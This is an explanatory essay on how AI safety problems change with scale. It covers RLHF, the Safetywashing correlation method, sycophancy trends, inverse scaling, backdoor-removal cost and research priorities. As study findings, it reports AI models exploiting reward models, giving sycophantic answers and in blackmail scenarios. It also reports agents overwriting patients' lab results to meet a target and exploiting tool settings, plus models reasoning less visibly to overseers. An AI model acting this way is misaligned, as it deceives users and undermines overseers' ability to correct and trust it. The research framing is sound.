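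Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF worked better on strong models than on weak ones, which suggests it was not just a temporary fix for weak models. Small models did worse on standard benchmarks after RLHF than before. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no examples, and about as well as before when it did. Bai and colleagues warn that studying only small models could have led to the wrong conclusion about RLHF.

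Larger reward models were also harder to exploit. To test this, the researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a language model against only one of them. After enough training, that reward model gave the language model higher scores than the other did, which suggests that the language model was exploiting quirks of the reward model it was trained against. With larger reward models, the two scores stayed close for longer. Larger reward models were also better at handling conflicting goals. A model trained only on helpfulness judged harmlessness much worse than chance, and the reverse was also true, but training on both worked better as the models grew.

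RLHF probably lasted because a better pretrained model improves both the assistant and the model that grades it, while the person's task stays simple. But people can reward only what looks good to them, as the robot hand showed. InstructGPT also learned to follow instructions even when they were harmful. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

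(None of this contradicts Sutton. RLHF is a learning method, and people contribute judgments to it without having to write down rules.)

### Human feedback in 2026

Human feedback is now a smaller part of a longer training process. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from InstructGPT's single sequence of steps to recipes that train many specialist models and merge them into one. In between, developers adopted *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model, and reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this kind of reinforcement learning as the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says developers often skip preference training entirely when training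 them.

General reinforcement learning has overtaken human feedback where a program can check the answer, but developers still use preferences where somebody has to judge quality. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, includes an RLHF stage to make answers concise, helpful and harmless. That stage takes its prompts from the dataset that Bai and colleagues released in 2022, but does not train on the human choices in it. Instead, an open reward model scores every answer, and a penalty discourages long ones. The two approaches also overlap. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* points out that both use the same algorithms and that developers now usually mix several kinds of reward.

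Some of the old faults remain. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that RLHF can amplify labelers' biases, errors in the reward model, wordiness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

### Hoogland's proposal

The AI safety researcher Jesse Hoogland proposed in *The Sweet Lesson* (2025) that safety methods in general should get better as developers give them more compute. Several research directions have this aim:

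- A model could reason about written safety rules before it answers, and follow them more reliably the longer it reasons.
- One team could attack a set of safeguards while another defends them, so that a longer contest gives a better estimate of whether a scheming model would get past them.
- Two AI systems could debate a question in front of a judge, with longer debates giving more confidence that honesty pays.
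- A separate system could estimate the risk of a proposed action, and come closer to the right answer with more computation.
- Interpretability tools could find the most important features or explanations first, then fill in the rest.

A method that improves with compute is no use if it converges on the wrong thing, so Hoogland adds that the ideal limit of each method has to be safe. Theorists would study what happens with unlimited resources, and experimenters would check whether real systems meet the theory's assumptions. For debate, that means asking whether honesty is the winning strategy and whether training finds it.

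One commenter asked what was new about the proposal, since researchers had talked about "scalable" alignment for years. Another replied that the word usually refers to supervising systems more capable than people. Such methods often improve with compute, but their designers rarely make that an explicit requirement. This seems a fair but modest defense.

A comment offers RLHF as a further example, but that example has a more serious problem. If developers keep training a model against a fixed reward model, the predicted reward keeps rising while the true quality eventually falls. Larger reward models delay this, so it matters which part of the system gets the extra compute.

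Sparse autoencoders, which are on Hoogland's own list, and adversarial training also suggest that improving with compute may not be enough. Sparse autoencoders improved on a score of doubtful use, and adversarial training may not keep up with attackers. A safety method has to improve on the problem people care about, and fast enough to keep up with whatever it defends against. Hoogland's condition about limits covers the first requirement better than the second.

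### Objections to the historical lesson

Brooks, a roboticist, replied to Sutton within about a week. He argued that machine learning moves human design elsewhere rather than removing it, since people still choose the network, assemble the training set and decide what the labels mean. Image networks of the time already depended on one human design, convolution, but had nothing built in to account for how lighting affects color. Brooks blamed this gap when a network misclassified a stop sign with tape on it as a speed limit sign. In his view, collecting enough images to train the network to handle color would be another way of building the knowledge in.

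TabPFN, which learns from artificial tables, fits this description very well. RLHF fits too, since its results depend on the contractors and on the instructions they received. Convolution has held up less well. Transformers without it now do better on many image tasks, although they need far more data.

Brooks wanted people to compare the total resources each solution uses, including human ingenuity, computation and energy. This standard is sensible but doesn't always favor specialized systems. Developers can spread the high cost of training a general model over thousands of tasks, while each specialized system needs its own experts. A specialized system may still be the better choice for someone with one task and a small budget.

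Another objection is that the winners may partly owe their success to the available machines. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) defines a hardware lottery as a case in which an idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software. Most of the components of deep learning existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications that deep learning requires. Researchers made deep learning practical in the 2000s by using graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

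The same thing could now be happening to other ideas. *Capsule networks* are meant to help image models better represent rotation and how parts form a whole. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips optimized for matrix multiplication. Hooker doesn't claim that they would have won on different hardware, and admits that such counterfactuals are hard to test. The history also partly supports Sutton, because neural networks overtook hand-written logic even though the popular programming languages had suited hand-written logic better for decades.

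Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Llama-3 8B, for example, outperforms Falcon 180B and BLOOM 176B, which have more than twenty times as many parameters. This is good evidence against judging a model by its size, but weaker evidence against the importance of compute, because developers can also use compute to train a small model on much more text. Progress did not slow down after the paper. General models proved famous conjectures in 2026, and much of that improvement came from better algorithms and reinforcement learning, which is roughly what someone who doubted the value of size alone should have expected.

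Sutton's choice of cases is harder to defend. All four fields are ones where search or learning won, and the economist Brad DeLong asks in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025) where the limits of such problems lie. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) make a related complaint in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*. Researchers can test the claim that error falls as a power law of compute, but they can't test the claim that new abilities will appear along the way, because it doesn't specify which abilities or when. The eleven programs in the table are not a random sample either. Most are famous, and a targeted program that works in a factory without attracting much attention is unlikely to become part of this debate.

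General models also draw heavily on targeted work, so Sutton's phrase "a colossal waste" is too strong. The transformer came from machine translation, AlphaFold 3 learned from AlphaFold 2's predictions, and RLHF came from experiments with simulated robots and Atari games. Even the research on pronouns and few-shot learning produced tests that later showed how good general models had become. Some targeted work mattered less, though. GPT-3's developers borrowed the vocabulary of meta-learning, but they would probably have built much the same model if nobody had published MAML.

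## Forecasting which safety problems scale will dissolve

Safety researchers would like to know in advance which of their problems scaling will solve, as it did pronoun resolution, and which will persist, as adversarial attacks have. To try to predict this, a group led by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety measured how closely scores on benchmarks described as tests of safety follow general ability (Ren, Basart et al., 2024, *Safetywashing*). If a score rises whenever models become more capable, ordinary progress will probably keep raising it. "Safetywashing" is the group's word for presenting that kind of rise as progress on safety. They wanted to isolate *differential safety progress*, meaning improvement in a safety property beyond what comes with general ability.

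### How the method works

The calculation has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary capability tests. This gives a matrix $B$ with one row per model and one column per test. Rescale each column so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1.
2. Find the *first principal component*, the set of weights $w$ that spreads the models out as much as possible. The capability score of model $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j B_{ij} w_j$.
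3. Rank the models by capability score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, where higher always means safer. Then compute the *Spearman correlation* between the two rankings. For $m$ models without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

The result is the benchmark's *capabilities correlation*. It is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

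Here is an invented example with five models, two capability tests and two safety tests:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | −2 | 25 | 80 |
| B | 40 | 20 | −1 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 0 | 35 | 70 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 1 | 55 | 40 |
| E | 70 | 50 | 2 | 60 | 50 |

Because there are only two tests and they are positively correlated, both get the same weight, about 0.71. Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below average on each, so its capability score is $2 \times 0.71 \times (-1.41) = -2$. The truthfulness ranking differs from the capability ranking only in the order of B and C. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the correlation is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$, or 90%. For resistance to flattery, the squared differences add up to 36, so the correlation is −80%.

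Ren and colleagues used twelve capability tests, including WinoGrande, HellaSwag, and sets of exam questions and mathematics problems. They ran the analysis separately on 26 chat models and 27 base models (pretraining only). A single component accounted for 71% of the variance among the chat models and 78% among the base models, so a single number for general ability retains most of the variation in test results. Among base models, the score on this component had a rank correlation of 96.5% with training compute.

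For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. A "safety" benchmark with a correlation in that range is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues classify correlations below 40% as low.

### Results for chat models in 2024

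| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids popular falsehoods | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that a grading model prefers | 78.7% |
| GPQA | answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
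| Discrim-Eval | treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| RMS calibration error | expresses confidence that matches its accuracy | 20.1% (with accuracy) |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | resists harmful requests | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −46.1% to −53.0% |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP | lacks knowledge useful for building weapons | −81.1% to −87.5% |

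Around half of the benchmarks in the study were highly correlated with capability. The results imply that scores on these benchmarks will keep rising whether or not safety researchers work on them, while jailbreaks, sycophancy and dangerous knowledge will stay the same or get worse.

Ren and colleagues also argue that intuitive arguments predict the correlations badly. For most areas, they list such arguments for and against working on the area and call them "dubious". In robustness, for example, scores on a fixed set of hard photographs correlated at 97.9% with ordinary accuracy, while robustness to a pixel-level attack correlated at −41.8%, although people make similar arguments about both.

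But one argument on their list did rather well. The argument is that understanding someone's feelings is different from wanting to help, and that AI systems may acquire the first without the second. This is close to what MIRI's researchers said about knowing and caring, and it fits the gap between ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and MACHIAVELLI, which tests conduct. Ren and colleagues notice the same gap but warn readers not to rely on it without measurements. This is sensible advice, but it is far from showing that arguments are useless.

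### Two measures of calibration that disagree

A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. Whether calibration improves with capability depends on how one measures calibration.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Let $c$ be the model's confidence in its chosen answer, and $p_c$ the share of answers at that confidence that are right. The score then splits into two parts:

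$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(p_c - c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[p_c(1-p_c)\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Suppose one model always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, so its first term is 0 and its Brier score equals its second term, $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Another model always reports 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is only $0.0081 + 0.09 \approx 0.098$. The overconfident model has a much better score because it answers more questions correctly.

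RMS calibration error is the square root of the first term alone, so it is 0 for the modest model and 9 percentage points for the overconfident one. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy on the same test had a 95.5% correlation with Brier score and a 20.1% correlation with RMS calibration error. They did not use the general capability score for this comparison. The Brier score is fine for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, but someone who used it to compare different models would conclude that scale was solving calibration when it was mostly raising accuracy.

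The choice of metric matters just as much for newer tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, in which a model reads records of an agent's behavior and labels each one safe or unsafe. Average accuracy across the two kinds of record has a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while accuracy on the safe records alone has a correlation of 0.16. The benchmark's official score is a worse measure than either, because a program that labels every record unsafe gets 0.69, outscoring five of the 21 real models.

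### Why a correlation is not a forecast

The method compares the 26 chat models, all open and from one short period, with each other at one time, but a forecast needs to hold for models that don't exist yet. In their blog post about the study, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) say that the correlations may change as models improve. TruthfulQA had apparently been less correlated with scale among weaker models, and they thought it reasonable to predict the same shift for sycophancy. A commenter added that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, so a positive correlation could reflect the training. WMDP's correlation could likewise turn positive if developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models.

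In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish a causal link and suggested that the method makes most sense among models built with the same techniques. This is a good suggestion, but it leaves fewer models to compare, and correlations from small samples are unreliable. Wang and colleagues at first found a strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared among 18 models (+0.02). When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

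Ranks also leave out how much the scores differ. If five models, in order of capability, scored 50.1, 50.2, 50.3, 50.4 and 50.5, the rank correlation would be perfect, but a difference of 0.4 points would not show that scale was solving the problem.

Finally, a benchmark may not measure the property people use it to study. GPQA was intended to support experiments on *scalable oversight*, in which people try to get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do. The correlation of 78% means better models answer more of the science questions. It is very weak evidence about whether a person could catch such a model giving a wrong answer on purpose.

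### How the forecasts have held up

The forecasts about knowledge look right so far, though somewhat trivially. By 2026, Wang and colleagues were using GPQA as half of their measure of general knowledge and did not suggest that it measured safety. Canale reports that false answers on TruthfulQA fell from 53% to 12% across the base models of one family, Qwen2.5, as size grew from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Moral knowledge had already improved a great deal with GPT-4.

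There were two forecasts for sycophancy. Extending the 2024 correlation predicted that it would get worse, while the blog post predicted that the trend would reverse. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. They sent each model 60 messages from a user leaning one way on a decision, such as how to invest or how much to give away, and had another model count the arguments for and against that leaning in the replies. Every model gave more arguments for the leaning than against it, but there has been no significant trend in either direction since 2024 (−0.24 percentage points a year, p = 0.77).

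Neither forecast did well, at least on this measure, though Ren and colleagues used a different one. Among Qwen2.5 base models, agreement with the user's stated view rose from 61% to 96% with size, so scale does seem to increase sycophancy. Companies probably reduce it in post-training. Conlon and Schwardmann found a possible motive for doing so. In their experiment, 1,500 people rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

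The same experiment shows that expert forecasts can be wrong. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% expected sycophantic advice to drive people with opposite leanings further apart. But the ordinary chatbot, although clearly sycophantic, brought their decisions closer together by about 0.2 standard deviations, apparently because it also gave people useful information.

The forecast that capability would not bring safety has mostly held for jailbreaks, although the correlation between the two is now positive rather than negative. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.08 between general knowledge and jailbreak resistance among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and +0.34 when they added newer models for a total of 41. The change is within the margin of error. Models with similar knowledge scores differed considerably in safety from one developer to another, which agrees with the UK AI Security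 Institute's view that engineering effort explains most of the recent improvement.

The evidence on harmful conduct is messier:

- In fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone or leak secrets, Wang and colleagues found that more knowledgeable models behaved worse (−0.44 among 21 models). With 40 models the correlation was −0.16, and the data can't rule out that nothing had changed.
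- *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests for dangerous tendencies in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality.
- *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that better instruction-following went with safer behavior among agents that operate a computer, especially for proprietary models.
- *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), on applying human rights to people's actual lives, found almost no benefit within two leading families. Going from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 added 0.71 points for capability and took 0.09 points off the average score for avoiding harm.

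Part of the disagreement may come from how the tests handle failed attempts. *LPS-Bench* leaves out runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task. AgentHarm, another test that Wang and colleagues ran, counts a failed attempt at something harmful as safe. Its top score among 18 models went to Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least knowledgeable. On a test like that, capability and safety could be negatively correlated just because weaker models fail at harmful tasks more often.

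These results support the 2024 study's broad division between knowledge and conduct, but they give little support to its exact figures or to the idea that a negative correlation one year means the problem will worsen the next.

### Trends that reverse

Even a clear trend within one family of models can reverse. The best-known collection of such cases comes from a contest described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), which offered up to $100,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse. The organizers received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes, but no submission met the standard for a higher prize. People find the tasks easy, and the organizers also tested them on models that entrants couldn't try, to guard against flukes.

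McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

- **Strong memories.** A larger model knows common text better and has more trouble departing from it. When the instruction is to repeat a sentence exactly, typo included, it corrects the typo. When a prompt redefines π as 462, it keeps using 3.14.
- **Imitation of human errors.** People often reason badly from "if P then Q", and a model that predicts human text well picks up the habit.
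- **An easier task inside the real one.** In one set of questions, someone has inserted "not" after "is", and models answer the original question.
- **Misleading examples.** The prompt shows several bets in which the good bets happened to win and the bad ones happened to lose. The model learns to judge by the outcome, then gets a good bet that lost wrong.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues then tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, which had about five times the training compute of the largest model in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four tasks. On six it was U-shaped, falling at first and then recovering, and on one it improved throughout.

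Their explanation, which they call speculative, starts from the idea that the real task contains an easier one. Each question with "not" in it has two possible answers, so a small model that can't answer questions at all scores about 50% by guessing. A medium-sized model answers questions well but ignores the "not", so it scores far below 50%. A large enough model handles the "not" correctly and scores well again. Anyone who had only the small and medium models would see a clear downward trend and wrongly predict that larger models would do even worse.

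Even where performance recovered, PaLM's largest version often did no better than its smallest. But a single worked example in the prompt ended the steady decline on all four remaining tasks. Trends can also reverse for the worse. In the contest's prompt-injection task, models improved with size at first and then declined.

Inverse scaling hasn't disappeared since. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 problems in standard benchmarks on which larger models do worse, in model families of up to 405 billion parameters. The effect is very large, partly because the problems were selected for showing it. They make up 4% to 11% of the benchmarks they come from. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) constructed tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, so inverse scaling isn't limited to model size.

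Sudden jumps would be an even bigger obstacle to forecasting, if they are real. Rylan Schaeffer's objection to all-or-nothing scoring also applies to safety tests. Suppose a test counts an agent's run as safe only if all 20 of its actions are safe. An agent that acts safely 90% of the time passes $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, of its runs. At 99%, it passes 82%. Somebody who tracked individual actions would have seen the improvement coming. But smoother scores may not predict every jump, because some tasks have no partly right answers.

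### The cost of fixing each risk

A correlation describes how bad a problem is as models grow. It doesn't describe how hard the problem is to fix. In October 2026 Canale, whose analysis of adversarial training came up earlier, proposed measuring the second quantity separately for every risk. The *burden* $B$ is the effort that a given method needs to bring a model of size $N$ to a fixed safety target:

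$$B = aN^{\alpha}$$

If the safety budget grows in proportion to $N$, a risk takes up a growing share of it only when $\alpha$ is above 1. When models become ten times larger, a burden with $\alpha = 0.6$, the exponent from that earlier analysis, grows about fourfold, so its share of the budget falls to 40% of what it was. With $\alpha = 1.15$, the burden grows by a factor of 14 and its share rises by 41%. After three such steps, the first risk's share is 6% of its original size and the second's is 2.8 times its original size. Canale chose 1.15 for a toy model, and nobody has measured the exponent for any real risk.

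Canale also ran a pilot on Qwen2.5 models. For the first three risks, he tested each base model on two-choice questions, then gave it small amounts of corrective training until it met the target without losing much general knowledge.

| Risk | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Target | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 53% to 12% | 10% | −0.05 |
| Risky attitudes, such as wanting power | 37% to 48%, with no clear trend | 5% | 0.48 |
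| Agreeing with the user's view | 61% to 96% | 55% | 0.89 |

Sycophancy got much worse as models grew, but larger models did not clearly need more examples to correct it. Its exponent is too uncertain to classify (the interval runs from 0.52 to 1.27), but the result suggests that a problem with a strongly negative capabilities correlation can still be easy to fix.

A fourth test used a planted *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. A trainer who knew the trigger could remove the backdoor with at most 256 examples at every model size, but a trainer who didn't know it failed with 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. Finding the fault was evidently the hard part, but the burden in Canale's formula covers only the training.

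The exponents also need caution because, as Canale proves, small models lead to underestimates of the effort needed when a risk is really a mixture of several that grow at different rates. For example, if 90% of the effort at the smallest size grows with an exponent of 0.6 and the other 10% with 1.15, the overall exponent there is about 0.66. That suggests a model a thousand times larger needs 92 times the effort, but the true figure is 339 because the faster-growing part comes to make up most of the total. In the pilot, the exponents for false answers and risky attitudes did rise toward the larger sizes. The result for false answers also weakened considerably when the target was to halve each model's own error rate, because the largest models had started so close to 10%.

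One independent author did this work, using open models of at most 72 billion parameters and one training method per risk. It is more useful as a proposal for what to measure than as a guide to the leading models of 2026.

### One risk, two directions

An exponent depends on the training method as much as on the risk, so the same risk could rise for one developer and fall for another. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, first published in December 2025 and later updated with newer models) found roughly this pattern. The benchmark gave agents 40 work assignments in which honest work falls short of a performance target. In one, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model overwrote the other 25 patients' lab results on the grounds that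 they were probably "data entry errors".

Misconduct rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Li and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model in two families:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Runs that became unsafe | Runs that became safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (20 to 120 billion parameters) | 28.8% | 36.2% | 10 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Qwen3.6 (27 billion parameters to Max-Preview) | 43.8% | 28.8% | 1 of 80 | 13 of 80 |

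The Qwen improvement is hard to attribute to chance, but the 10 to 4 split for gpt-oss could easily be luck. Li and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the gpt-oss result. The larger model examined its environment more closely, read its tools' source code and found settings it could exploit, while the smaller one just ran the tools and accepted the answer.

Misconduct was no easier to predict from a model's version than from its size. The newer version had a lower rate of misconduct than its predecessor in five of nine product lines and a higher rate in the other four. Only two changes clearly exceeded the noise, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between versions 4.1 and 4.20, and GPT's rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between 5.1 and 5.5.

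Ignorance explains little of the models' misconduct. When Li and colleagues asked the models to judge their own misconduct afterward, the models recognized between 61% and 96% of it as unethical. Scores on a test of moral knowledge alone could not have predicted which models would falsify the patient records.

### Readable reasoning

Forecasts can also fail for problems that scale seems to have helped with. Reasoning models' readable chains of thought were a safety benefit that nobody had set out to build. In early 2025, a forecaster could reasonably have expected oversight based on reading them to improve as models reasoned more. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes them harder to oversee.

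The same incentive could explain both developments. A reward for correct answers favors written steps as long as a model needs them to get the answer, but no longer favors them once the model can do the reasoning internally.

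## Choosing safety research when general progress may overtake it

Researchers and funders have to choose projects even though forecasts of which problems scaling will solve are rough. Several have proposed rules for choosing, but the rules conflict in some important cases.

### Persistence, neglect and rising stakes

Ren and colleagues advise moving effort to the safety problems that persist as models improve. In the blog post about the study, adamk and colleagues write that the rest "can be left to capabilities researchers". They worry that if AI systems start to automate AI research, safety teams may have only a small compute budget and could waste it on goals that amount to making models smarter. They also think that without measurements, priorities will depend on accidents such as what excites a grantmaker. Ideally, researchers would find training techniques that make a safety property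 improve along with capability.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, co-wrote an earlier post that proposes a similar rule. The rule is to consider, for each safety problem, how much general progress would help with it and how much work on it would speed up general progress. The post warns against teaching models "task preferences", such as which of two summaries people like better, because people prefer smarter models. That warning was accurate, since human feedback made language models much more useful as products, but it would also have counted against RLHF, one of the few safety methods that clearly lasted.

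Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, advises looking for safety work that ordinary industry efforts will not cover. This advice can conflict with Ren's rule. Jailbreaks persist with scale, but companies already put a lot of engineering into stopping them, so one more researcher may add little. A problem that scale will solve in five years may have nobody working on it until then. Shlegeris's rule is hard to apply because it requires forecasting what companies will do, which depends on customers and regulators as well as on technology.

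Boaz Barak disagrees more directly with Ren's rule in his March 2026 overview on Windows on Theory. He thinks models become better aligned as they become more capable, but too slowly for the rising stakes. Suppose a model's rate of serious errors halves every year, while the number of tasks people give it on which such errors matter triples. The number of serious errors then grows by half each year, even though a chart of alignment against capability would show strong improvement.

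Barak thinks that alignment will take many rounds of experiments, not just one clever idea. In this view, researchers need ways to turn large amounts of compute into better honesty, monitoring and intent-following, which is close to Hoogland's proposal. AI can help with the experiments, but Barak argues that people shouldn't wait for it to solve alignment, because companies will keep deploying it in riskier settings in the meantime. This position relies on models being able to monitor one another. Barak saw little sign of scheming or collusion that would prevent this, and warned that alignment would become hard even to measure if such behavior emerged.

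### An illustrative comparison of two projects

Ren's rule is a sensible starting point, but it leaves out some reasons to work on a problem that scale will probably solve. The problem can cause harm before scale solves it. The later solution may depend on early work, as InstructGPT depended on experiments with Atari games and simulated robots. The forecast may also be wrong, as it was for image classifiers in 2020. Even a high correlation can leave room for targeted work if the scores hardly vary between models, as adamk agreed in the blog post's comments.

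An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose a research group can take on only one of two projects, each aimed at a problem that causes 10 units of harm a year. The group counts harm over the next ten years.

- **Project A** has a 50% chance of fixing its problem after one year. Scale has an 80% chance of solving the same problem after three years, and otherwise won't solve it within the ten.
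- **Project B** has a 20% chance of fixing its problem after three years. Scale won't solve this problem at all.

The value of a project is

$$P(\text{success}) \times \text{harm per year} \times \text{expected years of benefit}$$

If project A succeeds, its fix is useful for two years when scale solves the problem and nine years when it doesn't. The expected duration of the benefit is $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 9 = 3.4$ years, so the project is worth $0.5 \times 10 \times 3.4 = 17$ units. Project B is worth $0.2 \times 10 \times 7 = 14$. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption.

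| Assumption | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 17 | 14 |
| Scale has a 95% chance of solving A's problem | 11.8 | 14 |
| Scale would solve A's problem after two years | 13 | 14 |
| Both problems do twice as much harm after year five | 22 | 24 |
| A company has a 50% chance of making A's fix at the same time anyway | 8.5 | 14 |
| Scale can solve A's problem only by using the project's results | 45 | 14 |

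Under the starting assumptions, Project A is the better choice even though its problem will probably go away, because it is quick and likely to work. It stops being the better choice once the chance that scaling will solve the problem passes about 89%. No existing forecasting method can reliably tell 80% from 90%, so predicting whether the problem will persist can't settle a choice this close. The change in the last row makes the largest difference, because if nobody else would do the early work, A's success prevents nine years of harm rather than an average of 3.4.

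The example leaves out catastrophes that people could not recover from. If project B reduced the risk of such a catastrophe, the comparison would depend mostly on how bad the group thought that catastrophe would be.

### OpenAI's recursive book summarization

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, worked on two problems at once, and scale later solved only one of them. The GPT-3 models they used could read 2,048 tokens at a time, which is a few pages, while the novels in their training set averaged more than 100,000 words. Their method works as follows:

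1. A simple program cuts the book into chunks, and the model summarizes each one. It also reads as many of the preceding summaries as will fit.
2. The program joins several summaries together, and the model summarizes those. This repeats until one summary is left. If each round shortened the text tenfold, a book of 200,000 tokens would shrink to 20,000, then 2,000, then 200.
3. For a sample of these steps, people write a good summary or choose the better of two. The model learns from their work through imitation and RLHF.

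OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents the project as a test of how people can supervise models on tasks that are hard to judge. To judge a summary of a whole book, a person has to read the book first, which would have made each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive. With the recursive method, a person judging the final summary could read the model's summaries of the parts instead. The short context window also made some kind of splitting necessary, but OpenAI didn't choose the project for that reason.

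Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries. Just over 5% of the best large model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and just over 15% scored 5 out of 7. On average, its summaries were much worse than human-written ones, and they often read like lists of events.

Some errors came from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model had only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. In a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet. Wu and colleagues told people to judge each summary only against the text the model had received, so people judging higher-level summaries could approve one that repeated an earlier mistake.

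Longer context windows have since made the splitting unnecessary for most books. In *Attention Flows* (2026), nine models summarized 150 novels. The longest had 488,101 tokens, about 240 times the size of GPT-3's context window, and fit in every model's context window. Developers still merge partial summaries when a text exceeds the model's window, as *BookAsSumQA* (2025) describes.

### Checking a summary without reading the book

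A person who hasn't read a book still has no easy way to check a summary of it. *FABLES* (2024) had people check 3,158 claims from model-written summaries of 26 books and found that all the models frequently left out key events. The paper describes hiring readers for such long texts as expensive and slow.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, used models as judges instead. For 25 classics, the researchers compared summaries that a model wrote from the full text with summaries it wrote from memory. The judges usually preferred the full-text summaries. *The Divine Comedy* was an exception, partly because some of Gemini 2.5's full-text summaries were incomplete, which the researchers confirmed by reading samples themselves. The judges also compared the summaries only on completeness, so a summary could win by including events that never happened.

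Wu and colleagues imagined a harder version of the task, in which a model summarizes an entire field of research. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested something close to it with 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When asked to judge whether each question had been studied, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98% of them as unstudied. In ordinary answers, it plainly said a question was unstudied only 8% of the time, and it tended to overstate what related papers had established. Across 22 models, the more capable ones made better judgments but had a larger gap between their judgments and what they reported.

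Zyskind's remedy was to have the model check each cited paper separately, then build a fixed answer from those checks and its own judgment. This raised Astra's figure from 8% to 95%. Like OpenAI's 2021 method, the remedy splits a large task into parts. The model no longer needs this splitting to read the text, but the splitting still helps people get an accurate report.

Debate between two AI systems, which is on Hoogland's list, can also help a judge who hasn't read the source, because each side can point out what the other has left out. In earlier experiments, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Results were mixed when the debaters didn't have that advantage.

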